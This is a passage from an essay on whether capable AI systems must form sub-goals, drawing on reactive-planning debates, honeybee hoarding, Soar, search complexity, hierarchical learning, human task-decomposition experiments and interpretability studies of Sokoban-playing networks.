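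Ginsberg objects to storing every response separately, which a system may not have to do. According to *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, a later paper on the dispute, Schoppers's defence relied largely on the fact that planning problems have structure. David Chapman replied to Ginsberg in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Chapman had written Pengi, a program he designed with Agre to play a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. He accepted that universal plans might have the problem Ginsberg described but denied that Pengi did. To show why, he described Blockhead, a similar program that efficiently solves the "fruitcake problem", a block-stacking task that Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal plans.

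An invented example shows how a few rules can replace an enormous table. Suppose a robot has nine blocks, each with one letter of the word FRUITCAKE, and has to stack them so that they spell the word from top to bottom. There are 4,596,553 ways to arrange nine different blocks into stacks. But the robot can manage with three rules, if at each step it first finds the lowest letter of the finished tower that is not yet in place:

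1. If anything is on top of that block, move the top block of the pile to the table.
2. Otherwise, if anything is on top of the place where the block belongs, move the top block of that pile to the table.
3. Otherwise, put the block where it belongs.

These rules work from any starting arrangement, and the robot never compares sequences of moves. It has no state that encodes "clear the K" as a goal, even when it spends several moves clearing the K.

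However, the robot does work out at each step which block comes next and where it belongs. If someone changed the recorded next block from K to A, the robot would start clearing A. "Put K on E" therefore comes close to being a represented sub-goal, although the robot didn't derive it from the goal of spelling a word. The programmer had already worked out that it is best to build a tower from the bottom. The same question applies to Pengi, which identifies things by their role in what it is doing, for example as the bee that is chasing it. When a system keeps track of the block it is about to kick, that record functions partly as a sub-goal.

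Chapman's reply therefore answers the argument that reactive systems must be impossibly large, but it doesn't show that a compact system can do without represented sub-goals. It is even weaker as a reply to Wang, because someone had to write new rules for each kind of task. But Ginsberg's argument doesn't show that sub-goals are necessary, because a system reasoning at the time of acting could compare whole sequences of actions instead.

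### Bees and natural selection

In winter, a honeybee colony lives on the honey it stored in summer and autumn. Penn State's *Winter bees* explains that the bees cluster and vibrate their flight muscles, which can keep the inside of the cluster above 32°C even when it is well below freezing outside. Oregon State University Extension's *How Honey Bees Survive The Winter* describes the surplus of honey as one of their biggest advantages over other bees. Workers that emerge in spring and summer typically live for about six weeks. One that emerges at the start of June will usually be dead by late July, months before the winter for which it stores food.

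In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that people know bees store honey for the winter, but the bees do not. Another replied that storing honey can be an effective way to make more bees even if the bees don't know why they do it. Both are right. Bees can behave competently without representing the purpose of their behaviour. A bee may well represent the location of the flowers it is flying to, but it lacks a state that represents storing honey as a means to surviving the winter.

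Natural selection can produce this arrangement without any foresight. Suppose two strains of bee are equally common and differ only in that one hoards honey, and as a result 80 per cent of its colonies survive each winter, compared with 40 per cent of the other's. After ten winters, the hoarders will outnumber the others by about 1,000 to 1.

One response is that the sub-goals are in the process that designed the behaviour. This is a good response in Herbert's case. Connell made the hand close when something broke the beam because the robot needed to hold the can, so he represented holding the can as a sub-goal. But natural selection doesn't represent anything. It can't favour a trait for its usefulness a thousand years later, whereas an engineer can build a part today for a machine she will finish next year. Any sub-goals in the selecting process are therefore ones an observer attributes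 to it. Evolution is also a reply to the possible objection that someone would need sub-goals to fill in the lookup table, because selection can produce well-adapted responses without them, although it may take millions of years.

It is less clear whether these examples are general enough to count. Bees are flexible within their way of life, but nobody could give a colony an arbitrary task. Evolution has solved a huge range of problems, and it counts as a general intelligence for Weinbaum and Veitas, but not for Wang, who requires a single system to adapt within its lifetime. Evolution also provides some evidence for the other side. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed out that it has so far produced either animals with narrow intelligence or people, who are generally intelligent and pursue goals. But people are only one case of general intelligence, and they inherited much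 of their psychology from animals that already pursued goals.

### Intelligence as a potential

The LessWrong discussion began with a question about the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced systems will want to make their own goals explicit. The poster asked why this should be true of an AI that was not designed around goals. One commenter found it hard to imagine an agent getting "a diversity of difficult things done in a complex environment" without forming goals and sub-goals. The commenter argued that general intelligence seems to require plans with many steps, and that planning seems to require goals.

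Another commenter replied that general intelligence is purely a potential, and that a system needs an incentive to use it. A human infant without any of the drives that evolution provides, such as hunger, fear of pain and desire for status, would have the same potential for intelligence as anyone else, but it would not grow up to seek wealth or rule a country. Similarly, a program with the basic machinery of general intelligence would not try to improve itself or take over the world unless someone gave it a reason to.

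If AIXI were certain that its reward would always be zero, every action would have the same expected reward, so it would have no basis for choosing one over another. It would still be the same agent, with the same ability to predict the consequences of its actions. The reply is therefore right that a system can be intelligent while it has no sub-goals, or even any goals. People accept something similar when they say that a mathematician is good at proofs even while she is asleep.

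But the first commenter was talking about what it takes to get difficult things done, and the reply doesn't show that a system could do them without sub-goals. A potential consists in what a system would do under certain conditions. If the infant later acquired a complex goal, like the child who wants to play in a band, the question would be whether it could achieve that goal without deriving sub-goals, which is where the disagreement started. The argument refutes the claim that a generally intelligent system must have sub-goals at all times. It leaves alone the more plausible claim that the system must be able to form them. (The same goes for machines that only predict, if they form no goals until someone uses them to pursue one.)

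The second commenter also made a stronger claim, that a designer has to specify how to achieve a goal as well as the goal itself. For instance, a system could want paperclips to come about through random fluctuations, and wait. That desire is coherent, but it differs from wanting as many paperclips as possible. A system that wanted as many as possible would be doing badly by its own standard if it just waited. And if the designer has to supply the means to every goal, the system lacks much of what people mean by general intelligence.

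A later LessWrong post, *Goal completeness is like Turing completeness for AGI*, suggests a way to test for the potential. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough memory, it can run any program that any other computer can. Similarly, a system is goal-complete if someone can give it any goal and it can very often steer events towards that goal. Herbert would fail, since nobody can ask it to fetch a newspaper. A commenter on the post objected that Turing completeness has a rigorous definition and "any goal" does not. The test is still useful here because it makes general intelligence depend on how a system responds to new goals, whether or not it has any to begin with. It doesn't settle whether the system has to form sub-goals in responding.

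The 2011 discussion also covered whether competence can exist without goals. One participant argued that being competent in many areas is the same as being goal-directed, since competence means succeeding at something. The original poster disagreed, and imagined being very good at saving people on Mondays and at killing them on Tuesdays. To the poster, it seemed easier to call this competence than to invent a goal that covered both. The first participant replied that the goal could be to maximise the number of people saved on Mondays plus the number killed on Tuesdays.

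### Finding goals in anything

If a goal can be as contrived as that, someone who believes that sub-goals are necessary can always find some. They can say that Herbert drives to tables to find cans, and that bees store honey to survive the winter. In the same discussion, a commenter defended such descriptions even for plants, saying that they act to maximise their number of offspring. An opponent replied that one could equally say that a leaf blown on the wind is trying to follow the path set by the laws of physics, and argued that a theory that can explain anything makes no useful predictions. Agre had the same complaint about planning. He found it frustrating to argue against because people could view anything in human life as an instance of it.

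The commenter answered that optimisation is a tool for modelling systems rather than a theory about them, so the fact that it applies to everything is not a flaw. It can also help with prediction. For example, once we know that water tends to move downhill, we can predict that it will be lower later. The opponent pointed out that this works only if we already know the goal.

This reply supports using the tool, but not the claim that sub-goals are necessary. If an observer only has to attribute sub-goals to a system for it to have them, that claim is trivial. Herbert and the bees would then not be evidence against it, but neither they nor people would be evidence for it.

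Attributing a particular goal is different, because the attribution can be wrong. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, another LessWrong post from 2011, describes a robot that fires a laser at anything blue. It keeps firing at a blue hologram because it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If its goal were to reduce the amount of blue in the world, as an observer might conclude, it would attack the projector instead.

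The same kind of test works for sub-goals. If a bee colony had the sub-goal of storing enough honey for the winter, we would expect it to stop once it had enough. But a colony with spare room and plenty of flowers nearby keeps storing honey well beyond what it needs, which is why beekeepers can take some of it.

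## When splitting a goal into parts saves computation

Wang's argument is about systems that have to work out how to do new things, with too little time and memory to consider every possibility. Herbert and honeybees don't have to work out anything new. A shortage of time and memory would force a system to form sub-goals only if splitting a goal into parts saved a lot of computation and no other method could save enough. Research on planning shows that splitting can save an enormous amount, although a bad split makes things worse. It is much harder to show that no other method could save enough.

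### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problem by one method. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of it. The method is means-ends analysis, in which the program gives itself three kinds of goal:

1. To transform one thing into another, it looks for a difference between them and sets the goal of reducing that difference.
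2. To reduce a difference, it looks up an operation that affects differences of that kind and sets the goal of applying it.
3. To apply an operation, it checks whether the operation's conditions hold. If they don't, it sets the goal of transforming the present situation into one where they do.

These goals lead to one another until the program reaches an operation it can carry out immediately. InstructionalDesign.org's *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* gives a trace of the program solving a logic problem, in which it has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The program starts by swapping the two halves. It then tries to make "if not P, then Q" match "Q or P". One rule doesn't fit, and making it fit would be no easier than the current problem, so the program drops that sub-goal. Another rule produces "P or Q", and a second swap finishes the proof. The program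 sets 16 goals to apply three rules.

The program represents these sub-goals and derives them itself, much as NARS does. It also needs someone to specify which operations affect which differences. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, thought that means-ends problem solving could describe human cognition in general, but that the account needs something more to explain why people improve with practice.

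### Soar and the gaps in a system's knowledge

Newell later developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar creates sub-goals only when it gets stuck. At each step, its rules propose operations and assign preferences among them. If these preferences select one operation, Soar carries it out and, as *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* notes, needs no sub-goal. Otherwise, Soar reaches an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists ties, conflicts, rejections and missing choices as the kinds of impasse.

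Suppose a shopping robot runs on Soar, and its rules propose both the market and the corner shop but give no preference between them. Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace containing a description of why the system is stuck, with the new sub-goal of breaking the tie. Soar might simulate going to each place and find that the market will be shut. It then chooses the corner shop and returns to the original problem. Laird explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that Soar automatically removes the substate once it has broken the tie.

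According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Soar also learns from each impasse by forming a new rule, or "chunk", that summarises the reasoning in the substate. In similar situations, the rule gives the answer directly, so Soar doesn't reach the impasse or form the sub-goal again. Soar therefore forms fewer sub-goals as it learns a task, as with practised skills in NARS.

This fits Wang's view that sub-goals come from insufficient knowledge. But a gap in knowledge only forces a system to respond in some way. The robot could have broken the tie by choosing at random or by running the same fixed search every time, but Soar's designers decided that it should form a sub-goal.

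### Bratman on partial plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason why limited reasoners need sub-goals. People don't have time to weigh everything at the moment of acting, so they settle some matters in advance. They also can't foresee every detail, so they make partial plans and fill in the rest later with sub-plans.

Suppose someone decides on Monday to visit her sister in York on Saturday. She doesn't reconsider her weekend every time it comes to mind, and she can turn down a Saturday dinner in London without comparing it with every other use of her evening. Her plan also means she has to work out how to get to York, so booking a train becomes a sub-goal. In Bratman's view, it would be irrational for her to keep the plan but fail to decide in time how to get there.

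This is a good argument that anyone who commits to partial plans needs to form sub-goals, since the plans would otherwise fail. It is less clear that a limited reasoner has to commit in advance. Agre's cook decides afresh at every moment, which works because what she needs is nearly always at hand in her kitchen. The same approach would not work for the traveller if the cheap seats sold out on Wednesday. So Bratman's argument applies best to goals that require early preparation or agreement with other people.

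### The arithmetic

Suppose a system has 10 options at each step and its goal is 12 steps away. There are 10¹² possible sequences, and checking them all at a million a second would take about eleven and a half days. Now suppose the system has two positions to pass through, one after four steps and the other after eight. It then has three stretches of four steps to search, with 10⁴ sequences in each, or 3 × 10⁴ in total. At the same speed, this takes 0.03 seconds.

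If there are *b* options at each step and the goal is *d* steps away, splitting the route into *k* equal parts reduces the number of sequences to search from *b*^*d* to *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*). The table shows how much this saving depends on what the system knows about its sub-goals.

| What the system knows | Sequences to check |
|---|---|
| No sub-goals | 10¹² |
| One sub-goal, at step 6 | 2 × 10⁶ |
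| Two sub-goals, at steps 4 and 8 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| Two sub-goals, at steps 1 and 2 | About 10¹⁰ |
| Ten candidates for the sub-goal at step 4, and ten for step 8 after each of those | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| That there are sub-goals at steps 4 and 8, but nothing about what they are | About 10¹² |

The longest stretch takes nearly all of the computation, so sub-goals close to the start are almost useless. The last row matters most for the argument about necessity, because it shows that a system saves nothing if any of the 10,000 positions it can reach in four steps might be the right sub-goal. It then has to continue from all of them. The saving comes from knowing which positions to aim for, and someone else could supply that knowledge. Even a vague idea saves a lot of work, since a system with 10 candidates at each stage does nearly half a million times less work than one with no idea.

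The calculation also assumes that the system can reach each sub-goal, that it can reach the final goal from there, and that achieving one sub-goal doesn't undo another. Splitting the goal doesn't guarantee the shortest route, because that route may bypass the sub-goals.

The computer scientist Richard Korf worked out the general case in *Planning as Search* (1987). He treated the distance between one sub-goal and the next as a basic measure of a problem's difficulty. He also showed that independent sub-goals save even more, because they reduce the number of options at each step as well as the number of steps. Suppose someone has to pack a bag and lay a table. Each job takes six steps, and at any moment there are 10 options, five for each job. Planning both jobs together means considering 10¹² possible sequences, while planning them separately reduces that to 2 × 5⁶, or 31,250.

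Korf showed that search can be reduced by abstraction, which means solving a simplified version of a problem and then filling in the details. In a problem with *n* possible states, one well-chosen level of abstraction reduces the amount of search from being proportional to *n* to being proportional to √*n*, and several well-chosen levels make it proportional to log *n*. Since *n* typically grows exponentially with the length of the solution, search with several levels grows only in proportion to that length.

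Craig Knoblock's *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning* also finds that hierarchy can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but only under assumptions that would be difficult to guarantee in general. One of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, a planner can begin by ignoring the two smaller ones, which leaves a plan of one move. Adding the middle disc gives three moves, and adding the smallest gives seven. At each stage the planner only has to fit moves of the new disc around those it has already planned. Knoblock (1994) later built ALPINE, a system that finds abstractions automatically. These abstractions preserve the structure of the simplified plan as the planner adds detail, and they significantly reduced search in his experiments.

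### When sub-goals get in each other's way

In the 1970s, Gerald Sussman of MIT described the best-known example of a split that goes wrong. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and a planner can move only one block at a time. The obvious sub-goals are "A on B" and "B on C". Many planners of the period finished one sub-goal before starting the next, and neither order works well here.

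| Approach | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Best plan | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The best plan uncovers A as the first step towards "A on B", then achieves "B on C", and then finishes "A on B". A planner that never undoes an achieved sub-goal can't solve the problem, whichever sub-goal it starts with, while one that can undo sub-goals succeeds but wastes moves.

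The Sussman anomaly counts against this particular split rather than against sub-goals in general. If the planner adds the sub-goal "C on the table" and then builds upwards, it never has to undo anything. The rules for spelling FRUITCAKE with blocks work for the same reason. But the original goal doesn't specify an order, so the planner or its programmer has to find one that works.

Sometimes the sub-goals have no convenient order. Korf (1985) pointed out that all known methods for solving the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube have to break sub-goals they have already achieved. Once some corners are in place, turning a face to position another moves them out again. Korf's program stored sequences of moves, called macro-operators, that disturb the finished corners and then restore them. A program has to search for these sequences only once and can then use them on any scrambled cube.

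#### The cost of finding sub-goals

The arithmetic leaves out the computation that finding sub-goals usually takes. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, note that finding the best way to divide a task by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. Dividing a task carefully therefore saves computation only if the system can find good sub-goals with little computation or use the same ones repeatedly. If a task takes 1,000 units of computation without sub-goals and 100 with them, and finding the sub-goals takes 9,000, the totals are equal after ten tasks, and the system saves computation from the eleventh onward.

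This complicates Wang's argument, because the systems he has in mind often face new tasks. But a new task can share parts with earlier ones. For example, someone who knows a building can use familiar doorways to reach a room she has never visited. If sub-goals help with only one task, finding them by exhaustive search may take more computation than they save.

Even when choosing a sub-goal takes no computation, having one can make a search slower, depending on how the search works. Correa and colleagues simulated several methods of crossing a simple grid, with and without a sub-goal halfway along. The sub-goal reduced the work for two systematic methods but increased it for a random walk, which would often have reached the destination without passing through the midpoint.

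### What makes a good hierarchy

Sub-goals can also speed up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error which actions bring rewards. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the system can choose a whole routine as if it were a single action. A standard version defines each routine by where the system can start it, what the system does during it, and when it ends. One routine could be "go to the doorway", with the doorway as its sub-goal.

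Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated learners finding their way through a grid of four rooms. A learner with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest route much sooner than one with no routines. But a learner with routines for reaching the corners did much worse than the one with none, because the corners were rarely on the way to anything and the routines mostly led to wasted time.

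Solway and colleagues then defined the best hierarchy for a collection of tasks as the one that minimises the geometric mean number of attempts a learner needs to find the solution to a task or sub-task. They compared four ways of treating the rooms, including leaving the map undivided. Dividing the map at the doorways was best, with a mean of 685 attempts, compared with 65,947 for the worst option. In their examples, the best sub-goals tended to be at bottlenecks, the few places that connect otherwise separate regions.

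On this account, how good a hierarchy is depends on the tasks it is used for. If every task began and ended in the same room, doorways would be poor sub-goals. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect sub-goals to save computation in environments with reusable structure, but not in others.

A learner may be able to find such structure with fairly little computation. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown (2024) let a system wander at random and then deleted the loops from its recorded path, reasoning that returning to the same place achieves nothing. They trained a neural network on the shortened paths, and it learned to suggest places between a starting point and a destination. Its suggestions were closer to the shortest route than those of networks trained on the unedited paths.

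Cheng and Brown used the suggested sub-goals in two ways. One system used them only in training, to shift its policy for distant destinations towards actions suited to nearer ones, which sped up learning. The other generated sub-goals as it travelled and used a simple policy to move between nearby places. The second system did better on a navigation task.

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) offers another way to tell when splitting helps. It measures a problem's "width", which is roughly how many facts a planner has to keep track of together. Its search keeps a situation only if it contains a new fact or a new combination of facts, up to a fixed number of facts. With 1,000 facts, a search that looks for new single facts keeps at most 1,000 situations, while one that looks for new pairs may keep around half a million.

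They found that many standard planning problems have a small width when the goal is a single fact, such as "A is on B". Most real goals combine several facts, so they used the same search to achieve the facts one at a time, and this worked well in practice. Their result suggests that many problems are easy once divided, although people designed these test problems and may have favoured ones that are easy to divide.

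### Programs that search with and without sub-goals

*Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź et al., 2021) compared a program that searches using sub-goals with an ordinary best-first search, which considers one action at a time. A neural network trained on solved problems predicts what the situation would look like a few steps further on, typically three or four, and the program treats these predictions as candidate sub-goals. A second network looks for actions that reach each one, and a third estimates how far each is from the solution, so that the program can explore the most promising first.

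The program with sub-goals solved many more problems than the ordinary search. On proofs of mathematical inequalities 15 steps long, with a limit of 100 positions examined, it solved 91 per cent and the ordinary search solved 24 per cent. With a limit of 400, the figures were 91 and 47 per cent. In Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, it solved 77 per cent of the largest boards, and the ordinary search solved 58 per cent. It solved nearly every Rubik's Cube, while the ordinary search solved fewer than 10 per cent.

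On small Sokoban boards, only about 65 per cent of the sub-goals brought the program closer to the solution, while 17 per cent took it further away and 5 per cent made the puzzle unsolvable. In the other two domains, the program discarded about half of its proposed sub-goals because it couldn't reach them. A program can evidently benefit from sub-goals even when many are poor, if it considers several and checks them.

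#### A fairer comparison

Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, found that this advantage is less consistent than it first appeared. They gave every program the same estimates of distance to the solution and counted every position a program visited, including those between sub-goals. The advantage of sub-goals on the Rubik's Cube disappeared when the training examples all came from a single source, such as scrambles played backwards, the kind of data Czechowski and colleagues had used. Much of the original gap on the cube therefore probably came from comparing sub-goal search with a weak version of ordinary search.

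Sub-goals did help under particular conditions, such as when the estimates of distance to the goal were unreliable. An ordinary search relies on the small improvement from a single step, which errors in the estimates can easily hide. A jump of several steps makes a larger difference, which is easier to detect. Using a mathematical model in which the estimates had large errors, Zawalski and colleagues calculated that a search moving one step at a time would advance 0.025 steps towards the goal per action, compared with 0.175 for a search using sub-goals eight steps apart.

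Sub-goals also helped when there were many possible actions. When the researchers gave the programs 100 copies of every move on the Rubik's Cube, the success rate of every ordinary search fell below 35 per cent, while the programs with sub-goals were largely unaffected. This test is rather artificial, since an ordinary search could be modified to ignore duplicates. But the programs with sub-goals also had a clear advantage on the inequality proofs, where the large number of actions is inherent to the problem.

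In Sokoban, 13.7 to 22 per cent of the positions that ordinary searches encountered were dead ends, compared with 8.9 to 12.7 per cent for searches with sub-goals. Sub-goals also helped on unfamiliar boards, but only if they weren't too far away. One program that used sub-goals twice as distant did well on familiar boards but much worse on unfamiliar ones, probably because it could no longer reach the sub-goals it predicted. This complicates the argument that novelty calls for sub-goals, because novelty also makes good sub-goals harder to find.

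#### Learning sub-goals from failed searches

*Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) removed the need for solved examples. When the program runs out of time on a problem, it groups the positions it has visited into clusters and trains on getting from one cluster to the next. It then uses the learned sub-goals to judge which individual actions are worth trying, so a bad sub-goal can mislead the search but can't stop it from eventually finding a solution.

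They added these sub-goals to two existing search programs, LevinTS and PHS*. Both use a learned policy to decide which actions to try, and PHS* also estimates the distance to the goal. Each program had 16 hours to learn to solve 10,000 hard problems of each kind. CraftWorld involves collecting materials to make tools, BoulderDash involves collecting diamonds and keys to open an exit, and the travelling salesman problem here means visiting every city on a grid and returning to the start.

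| Problem | Program | Solved without sub-goals | Solved with sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraftWorld | PHS* | 54 | 9,985 |
| CraftWorld | LevinTS | 73 | 9 |
| BoulderDash | PHS* | 19 | 10,000 |
| BoulderDash | LevinTS | 16 | 31 |
| Travelling salesman | PHS* | 0 | 10,000 |
| Travelling salesman | LevinTS | 0 | 10,000 |

In CraftWorld and BoulderDash, these very large gains appeared only when the program had both sub-goals and an estimate of distance. Either one alone achieved almost nothing. Sub-goals were less useful in Sokoban, where PHS* initially learned faster without them. Tuero and colleagues suspect their clustering method fails to find helpful structure in that game.

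Weighted A*, an older method that uses an estimate of distance but no sub-goals, solved all 100 of the hard CraftWorld test problems. It examined an average of about 314,000 positions per problem, compared with about 3,100 for PHS* with sub-goals. Whether these problems require sub-goals therefore depends on how many positions a program is allowed to examine. On hard BoulderDash problems, weighted A* solved only 16 out of 100 even with a limit of 512,000 positions, while PHS* with sub-goals solved them all.

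### How people divide tasks

If sub-goals are a way of saving computation, people should choose ones that let them plan with less of it. Solway and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a small imaginary town by memorising which of its ten locations were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose a site for a bus stop that would help them make deliveries. The town had a single bottleneck, and participants picked the two locations there as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

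Choosing a bus stop might prompt people to think about the town in an unusual way, so two other experiments left out that choice. In one, ten people named a location on the shortest route between two places, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and their correct answers were faster when the location was at the boundary between two regions. The final experiment used the Tower of Hanoi. Some problems had two equally short solutions that crossed different numbers of boundaries between regions of the puzzle. Of 35 people, 17 more often chose the solution with fewer crossings and seven more often chose the other.

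These experiments support the idea that people plan by region, but their layouts had obvious bottlenecks, and many theories predict that people will use these. For example, the model in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) groups locations into clusters and reproduces the preference for naming the bottleneck. Correa and colleagues therefore used much more varied layouts. They randomly selected 30 networks of eight locations, many without an obvious bottleneck. Each of the 806 people whose choices they analysed practised finding their way around one network, then said which location they would use as a sub-goal on various journeys.

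Among theories of what sub-goals are for, the one that best predicted people's answers was that sub-goals reduce the computation needed for planning, assuming people plan by looking a short way ahead and then gradually further. A simple rule of thumb, choosing locations that are on many shortest routes, predicted their answers even better. This rule picks out similar sub-goals and takes much less computation than working out the best ones, which suggests how people might avoid that computation.

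The evidence that these sub-goals guided people's behaviour is weaker. People who chose sub-goals more often took somewhat shorter routes. But when several routes were equally short, the ones people had chosen earlier passed through the sub-goal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The instructions also suggested that setting sub-goals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which sub-goals people choose than of whether they would have used any unprompted. Their preference for central locations doesn't settle whether they used sub-goals, since Li and McClelland's networks had the same preference.

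Sub-goals can also reduce how much a person needs to know. *A space of goals* discusses a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker who heads straight for a hut beside a stream might miss it in fog, reach the stream, and not know which way to turn. If she deliberately aims upstream of the hut, she knows to follow the stream down when she reaches it. The route is longer, but she needs much less precise information.

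### Other ways to save computation

Even so, a limited system needs sub-goals only if the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to remember where the search has already been. On an open grid with four directions, there are about 16.8 million sequences of 12 steps, but many lead to the same places, so a search that never examines a place twice considers at most 313 places. Two sub-goals would reduce that maximum to 123, but memory already provides nearly all of the saving. Memory works here because the grid is small. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, far too many to remember.

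A system that knows exactly what the goal looks like can also search from both ends at once. In the example with 10 options and 12 steps, searching six steps forwards from the start and six steps backwards from the goal means checking about 2 × 10⁶ sequences, as many as with a known sub-goal halfway. The two searches meet at a midpoint that the system didn't aim for. But this method is of little use if the goal is vague, like staying healthy, or if the system can't work out which situations lead to a given one.

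A more general alternative is to use a better heuristic, which is a rule for estimating the distance to the goal. *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A\** analyses a common method of finding shortest solutions and concludes that a heuristic reduces the effective depth of the search by a constant. If that reduction is four steps and there are 10 options at each step, a 12-step problem requires searching about 10⁸ sequences and a 24-step problem about 10²⁰. With known sub-goals every four steps, the 24-step problem requires only 6 × 10⁴. So sub-goals save more computation as problems get longer, at least compared with a heuristic of fixed quality.

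With a perfect heuristic, however, a system would not need to search, since it could always take the step with the best score. Dold and Helmert (2024) show that a planning task can be rewritten, with only a polynomial increase in its size, so that a fairly simple heuristic leads to the goal without backtracking. A system using such a heuristic would score situations without treating any of them as a target. But the result guarantees only that the heuristic exists, and finding it could be as hard as solving the original problem. Sub-goals have the same difficulty, since both methods replace search with knowledge that the system has to get from somewhere.

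Abstraction doesn't necessarily involve sub-goals either. A planner can treat each step of a simplified solution as a sub-goal, as Knoblock's does, or it can use only the length of that solution to estimate how far away the goal is, and then search the original problem in the ordinary way. The estimate makes the search more efficient, but the planner never tries to reach any particular step of the simplified solution.

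Reusing learned responses can save the most computation, because a system that has a stored response doesn't need to search for one. Soar's chunks and Korf's stored sequences both work this way. But Soar had to work through a sub-goal once before it could skip it, and Korf's sequences are useful because they achieve one sub-goal while preserving the others. Reuse would replace sub-goals more completely if a system could learn responses without using sub-goals and apply those responses to problems substantially different from the ones it learned on.

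Sub-goals are therefore most useful when a problem has fairly independent parts, searching it from start to finish would take a lot of computation, and the system can easily tell where the parts divide. Many everyday tasks are probably like this, which is a good reason to expect a capable system with limited resources to use sub-goals. This doesn't prove that such a system must use them, because experiments that compare particular programs can't rule out every compact policy, heuristic or abstraction that works without sub-goals.

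## Whether trained networks form sub-goals they were not built to form

NARS, Soar and the programs that search with sub-goals have them because someone built in a way to form them. Most neural networks have no such mechanism built in. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections until its outputs score well, and nobody specifies the steps between input and output. If these networks develop sub-goals anyway, that supports the claim that capable machines need them in practice. Solving the same problems just as well without sub-goals would count against it. A network could perform well either way, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to tell whether it uses sub-goals.

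### Probes and interventions

A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers that changes with each input. A probe is a simple model that researchers train separately to predict something from those numbers. For instance, they could record a chess network's activity in thousands of positions, note where the queen is three moves later, and train a probe to predict that square. If the probe also works on new positions, the activity contains information about where the queen will go.

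A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information. The probe may have computed the answer itself from the network's record of the current position. To check, researchers compare it with probes given only the raw position, or the activity of a network with random weights. Even if the network did compute the answer, the answer may play no part in the choice of move. It could predict the move without causing it, in which case removing it would leave the move unchanged.

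In an intervention, researchers change part of a network's activity while it is running and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Only an intervention can show that the activity guides behaviour, as a represented sub-goal must. Researchers also try random changes of a similar size for comparison, since any large disturbance to the network is likely to affect its behaviour.

A successful intervention does not always show that a network has a sub-goal. Some activity near a network's output encodes only the next action, and changing it will nearly always change what the network does. Similarly, the basic route-finder's list of turns steers the car, but no entry in it is a sub-goal. To show a sub-goal, researchers also need evidence that the network works out how to reach the target they have inserted.

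### Sokoban

The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that researchers at DeepMind trained by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps a memory from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84 per cent for a rival system built to simulate the future.

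Making the network wait for a few moves at the start of a level improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. Guez and colleagues treated this improvement as a sign of planning, as they did the network's ability to learn from limited data and cope with unfamiliar levels. They deliberately judged planning by behaviour, but a complicated set of learned reactions might produce the same behaviour, so their results support only attributed sub-goals.

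Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the internal activity of a network of the same design. For each square on the board, the probes predicted which way a box would next leave it, if at all, and from which direction the player would next step onto it. They were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

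They then built 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which the player could. Without intervention, the network took the short route. To steer it onto the long route, they added the activity that their probes associated with "never" to squares on the short route, and the activity for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The network then solved 56 to 81 per cent of the box levels by the long route, depending on which layer they changed, and 90 to 99 per cent of the player levels. Random changes had this effect in 4 to 34 per cent of cases.

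The box levels provide the better evidence of a sub-goal. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left, so whenever the box's route turns, the player has to walk round to another side. When the researchers changed only the plan for the box, the network still worked out where the player had to walk. Unlike the entries in a route-finder's list, moving the box along that route was therefore a target that the network found ways to achieve.

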